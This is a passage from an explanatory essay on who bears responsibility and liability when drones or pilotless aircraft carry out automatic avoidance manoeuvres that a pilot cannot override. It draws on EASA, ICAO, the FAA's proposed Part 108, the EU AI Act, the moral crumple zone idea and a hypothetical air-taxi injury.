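Whether a flight counts as autonomous affects who is responsible for it. Autonomous drones may not fly in the EU's "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no authorisation. In the next category up, the company operating the drone must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the operation is autonomous, properly allocate the pilot's duties under its own procedures.

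Other definitions use different criteria. In a 2020 FAQ answer, EASA described fully autonomous drones as flying without any need for a pilot to intervene. Wing's delivery drones come close to that description, but a pilot can still command them, so they are not autonomous under the regulation. *Autonomous Operations Basics* gives a definition used in guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, in which an autonomous aircraft does not allow the pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. Locking the pilot's controls for fifteen seconds would hardly make an aircraft autonomous in that sense.

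### ICAO and the pilot in command

ICAO's rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the flight whether or not they are handling the controls, and ICAO applies the same principle to a remote pilot in command. Its 2011 circular on drones accepted that pilots would use autopilots, but ruled out replacing the pilot's responsibility with technology in the foreseeable future.

An automatic avoidance manoeuvre is compatible with this position, because a pilot can be responsible for a flight without touching the controls. It is harder to say what that responsibility means during the seconds when the pilot can do nothing.

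The EU's basic aviation regulation is more demanding. It defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting the flight safely, who, when the aircraft flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. Taken literally, this definition fits nobody during a manoeuvre that cannot be overridden. Under the exception in EASA's guidance, the flight does not count as autonomous, but the pilot still has no control during the manoeuvre.

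### Part 108 and the responsible company

The FAA's proposed Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, departs further from ICAO's model. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, according to Ryan, so the provisions below come from the August 2025 proposal and may change.

DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's argument that drone companies increasingly rely on technology instead of human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take over. The FAA proposes what it calls a corporate responsibility model, which would move some responsibilities from individuals to organisations. The company would have to meet the safety requirements and make sure that its staff do too.

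Within the company, the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of every aircraft. FAA rules give a pilot in command almost the same responsibility for a single flight, but the supervisor would not fly the aircraft. A flight coordinator would oversee individual flights and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If so, a manufacturer could decide, with the FAA's approval, that nobody needs to watch its aircraft in flight.

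The proposal would also let a coordinator give simple commands, such as a new heading or altitude, through buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but not steer with a stick or throttle. The drone would have to detect and avoid other aircraft automatically, at least those that broadcast their position. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the type of drone in the previous 12 months, which leaves little time to rehearse rare emergencies.

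Industry groups and many operators objected that these controls would stop humans from intervening as a safety backstop, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. The objection is weak for time-critical emergencies. NASA's drone pilots responded to collision advisories fastest when they only had to click a button, and a human can't serve as a backstop for an aircraft that has to act within a second or two. The objection is stronger for slow problems, such as guiding a damaged drone past an obstacle that is missing from its map.

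DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposed dropping the remote pilot because established aviation jobs come with clear standards and accountability. This objection is separate from whether the pilot could act in time. Moving responsibility to the company gives the public an organisation to hold to account, but it can also make it easier for everyone inside the company to assume that someone else is checking.

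The proposal's right-of-way rules would also give some pilots a duty they could not reliably carry out. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, with exceptions that include areas near airports and the busiest airspace. A pilot in an old aeroplane would struggle to see a small drone in time, and the drone might not detect the aeroplane either. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, says that existing technology does not allow two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and that the FAA had not identified further steps towards it.

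Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). A pilotless air taxi would need approval under other rules, so its operator could not simply adopt the corporate model. Reliable Robotics expects its uncrewed cargo aircraft to keep a remote pilot who is responsible and accountable for the flight. Brandon Suarez, a vice president there, told The Air Current that this is partly because aviation is already set up this way and the company does not want to change it.

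### Europe's rules for onboard AI

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much authority the human keeps. At level 1, the AI supports a person, for example by analysing information or suggesting a decision. At level 2, the AI and the person work as a team. The AI carries out actions under the person's direction at level 2A, and makes and carries out decisions under supervision at level 2B. At level 3A, the person has authority to respond only when the system raises an alert, and at level 3B nobody supervises.

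An automatic avoidance manoeuvre that the remote pilot can watch and stop would fit level 2B. If the link is down or the controls are locked, the manoeuvre looks more like level 3. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives detailed guidance only for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA built on that work in its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which covers human oversight as well as the checking of data and software. Manoeuvres the pilot cannot stop have the least guidance, though they raise the hardest questions about oversight.

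Many protective functions may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so a ground collision avoidance system that compares a predicted path with a terrain map probably falls outside the definition. ACAS Xu is harder to classify, because a computer worked out its tables by optimisation before the flight. Researchers have also compressed an early version of those tables into neural networks, which would more clearly be AI even if they gave nearly the same advice. A pilot's legal protection in the same manoeuvre could therefore depend on how the software stores its decisions.

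Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, decide not to use it, override it and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. But Article 14 does not apply directly to drones. The Act lists them among products that already have their own safety laws, and most of its requirements apply to manufacturers of those products only through those laws. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements into account, and it will do so mainly through EASA's proposals.

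Even if Article 14 applied directly, it would probably not forbid every manoeuvre that cannot be overridden. It provides for stopping a system in a safe state, and an aircraft that is still pulling up to avoid the ground is not in a safe state. For that manoeuvre, being able to disarm the function before the flight might be proportionate oversight. A 19-minute automatic landing that a healthy pilot could not interrupt would be much harder to justify.

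### Authority without time

People often blame an operator for misreading a situation, failing to predict what would happen or failing to act. Inagaki and Sheridan think it unfair to blame someone who had no time to act, and they point out that an operator who understood everything correctly could still run out of time.

The argument depends on the difference between having authority to act and being able to act. Blame normally requires that a person could have acted differently. A remote pilot with full authority but a 2.5-second link and display delay has no chance to intervene in a two-second manoeuvre.

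But many emergencies begin before their last few seconds. A remote pilot who has no time to respond to a resolution advisory may have ignored a yellow alert for the minute before it, or launched with the automatic avoidance function broken. Under Inagaki and Sheridan's argument, the pilot is free from blame only for the final seconds, so investigators still have to examine what came earlier.

Another objection is that having a single responsible person is useful even when that person is not at fault. If everyone can say they had too little time, nobody may feel obliged to prepare. This is a reason to make someone accountable, which is different from blaming them. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that accountability is more than the responsibility to perform a task, and can rest only with a person or an organisation made up of people. An accountable person has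 to explain what happened, blame implies that they did something wrong, and liability means that they have to pay. A person can face any one of these without the others.

Suarez described the practical question as what information and capability a person needs before others can hold them accountable for an aircraft. A company that wants an accountable remote pilot should be able to list that information and capability before the first flight.

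### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control over a system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame. A light had led them to think a valve was shut, but it showed only that the command to shut it had been sent. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they suddenly had to fly by hand. Elish argues that the focus on the pilots' mistakes drew attention away from how automation had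 shaped the situation and their skills.

Elish chose these case studies, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Experiments on public opinion offer some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues found that when only the human or only the machine erred, people put more blame on the one that had erred. When the two shared control of a car and both erred, people blamed the machine less. Participants were judging written scenarios about cars, and a court would have much more evidence.

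A person in the crumple zone may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the operator behind the wheel to intervene. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator failed at a job that attentive people could sometimes do, but Uber had designed a test that depended on someone staying alert through hours of monitoring.

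The Colorado landing, in which two conscious pilots let Autoland continue, could have ended similarly. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, so the crew relied on a pilot's general authority to break rules in an emergency. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, even if they lacked the information to supervise the system properly.

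A remote pilot is especially exposed to blame because the ground station can record every alert and click, which gives investigators a precise list of what the pilot failed to do. It is harder to record that the pilot was watching 11 other aircraft or had stopped trusting an alarm that was usually wrong. A fair investigation would compare the pilot's response with other pilots' responses under the same workload, not with the response time the designers assumed.

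### A collision avoided and a passenger hurt

Suppose a pilotless air taxi is carrying four passengers while a remote pilot supervises it and two others. Another aircraft converges, and the taxi's collision avoidance function starts a climb. The aircraft miss each other, but a passenger who has unfastened a seat belt falls and breaks an arm. The standards for ACAS Xu make the automatic mode optional, so the operating company chose to use it.

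The remote pilot has the weakest connection to the injury. The passenger falls in the first second or two of the climb, and NASA's drone pilots needed about 15 seconds to take over from failed automation. A working override would not have helped, and using it might have caused the collision. The pilot should still answer for a decision to override, because stopping a correct escape is a deliberate act rather than a failure to react to a wrong manoeuvre within two seconds.

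The company is the best candidate to compensate the passenger. It decided how many aircraft the pilot would supervise, armed the function and set the rules on seat belts. It also earns money from the flight and can insure it.

For international airline flights, the Montreal Convention already works this way. An airline is liable if an accident on board injures a passenger, and for damages up to 151,880 special drawing rights (about $200,000), it cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful. It can pay less if the passenger was negligent, for example by ignoring an instruction to fasten a seat belt. The claim does not depend on whether a person or a computer was flying, and the passenger doesn't have to explain how the avoidance software works. On a domestic flight in the United States, the passenger would usually have to prove that someone was negligent or that a product was defective,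 which may be impossible if everything worked as intended.

A weakness of making the company pay is that it may not be able to change the design. Suppose its fleet makes 300 automatic avoidance manoeuvres, 100 of them in response to real danger, and one manoeuvre in 100 injures a passenger. The company pays for three injuries, and on average two come from needless manoeuvres. It has good reason to want fewer of these, but only the manufacturer or the people who tuned the software can change when the system acts. The company therefore needs a right to recover money from them, or at least a contract that requires them to investigate needless manoeuvres.

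The manufacturer should answer for defects. After the 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the victims' families. The EU's product liability directive treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It would still be hard to call a climb defective if it prevented a collision, unless a gentler climb would have worked as well.

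The manufacturer did not make all the choices behind the climb, though. The FAA sponsored the development of ACAS X, and an industry committee published the standards that manufacturers follow. Public authorities therefore helped set the penalties that determine how readily the system orders a climb.

The passenger probably could not sue the FAA for approving the system. In 1984 the US Supreme Court blocked claims over the government's certification of a Boeing 707 that caught fire in flight, because the law protects the government's policy judgements from such suits. Some protection makes sense because a regulator that paid for every injury might refuse to approve functions that save far more people than they hurt. But a regulator can still explain its choices publicly and revise them, as the NTSB has asked the FAA to consider doing with the altitude limits on collision advisories.

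Fault depends on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| The danger was real and appeared only 30 seconds before closest approach | Probably nobody |
| The pilot ignored a yellow alert for a minute before the climb | The pilot, or the company if it gave the pilot too much to do |
| The other aircraft was about to level off, and the system worked as designed | Nobody for this climb, but the designers and regulator should review the thresholds if it happens often |
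| A faulty sensor reported an aircraft that was not there | The sensor's maker or maintainer, and the designers if one bad sensor was enough to start the climb |

In every row, the company could compensate the passenger first and settle fault later, so the passenger would not have to wait for investigators to work out whether a collision would have happened.

To find out whether needless climbs are common, a regulator needs reports of manoeuvres that hurt nobody. The FAA's fact sheet lists events that companies would have to report for the drones that Part 108 would cover, including precautionary landings, loss of control and damage above $500, but it does not mention automatic avoidance manoeuvres that end safely. If the final rule leaves them out too, each company may know how often its own drones climb needlessly, while the regulator that approved the thresholds sees mainly the cases that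 went wrong.
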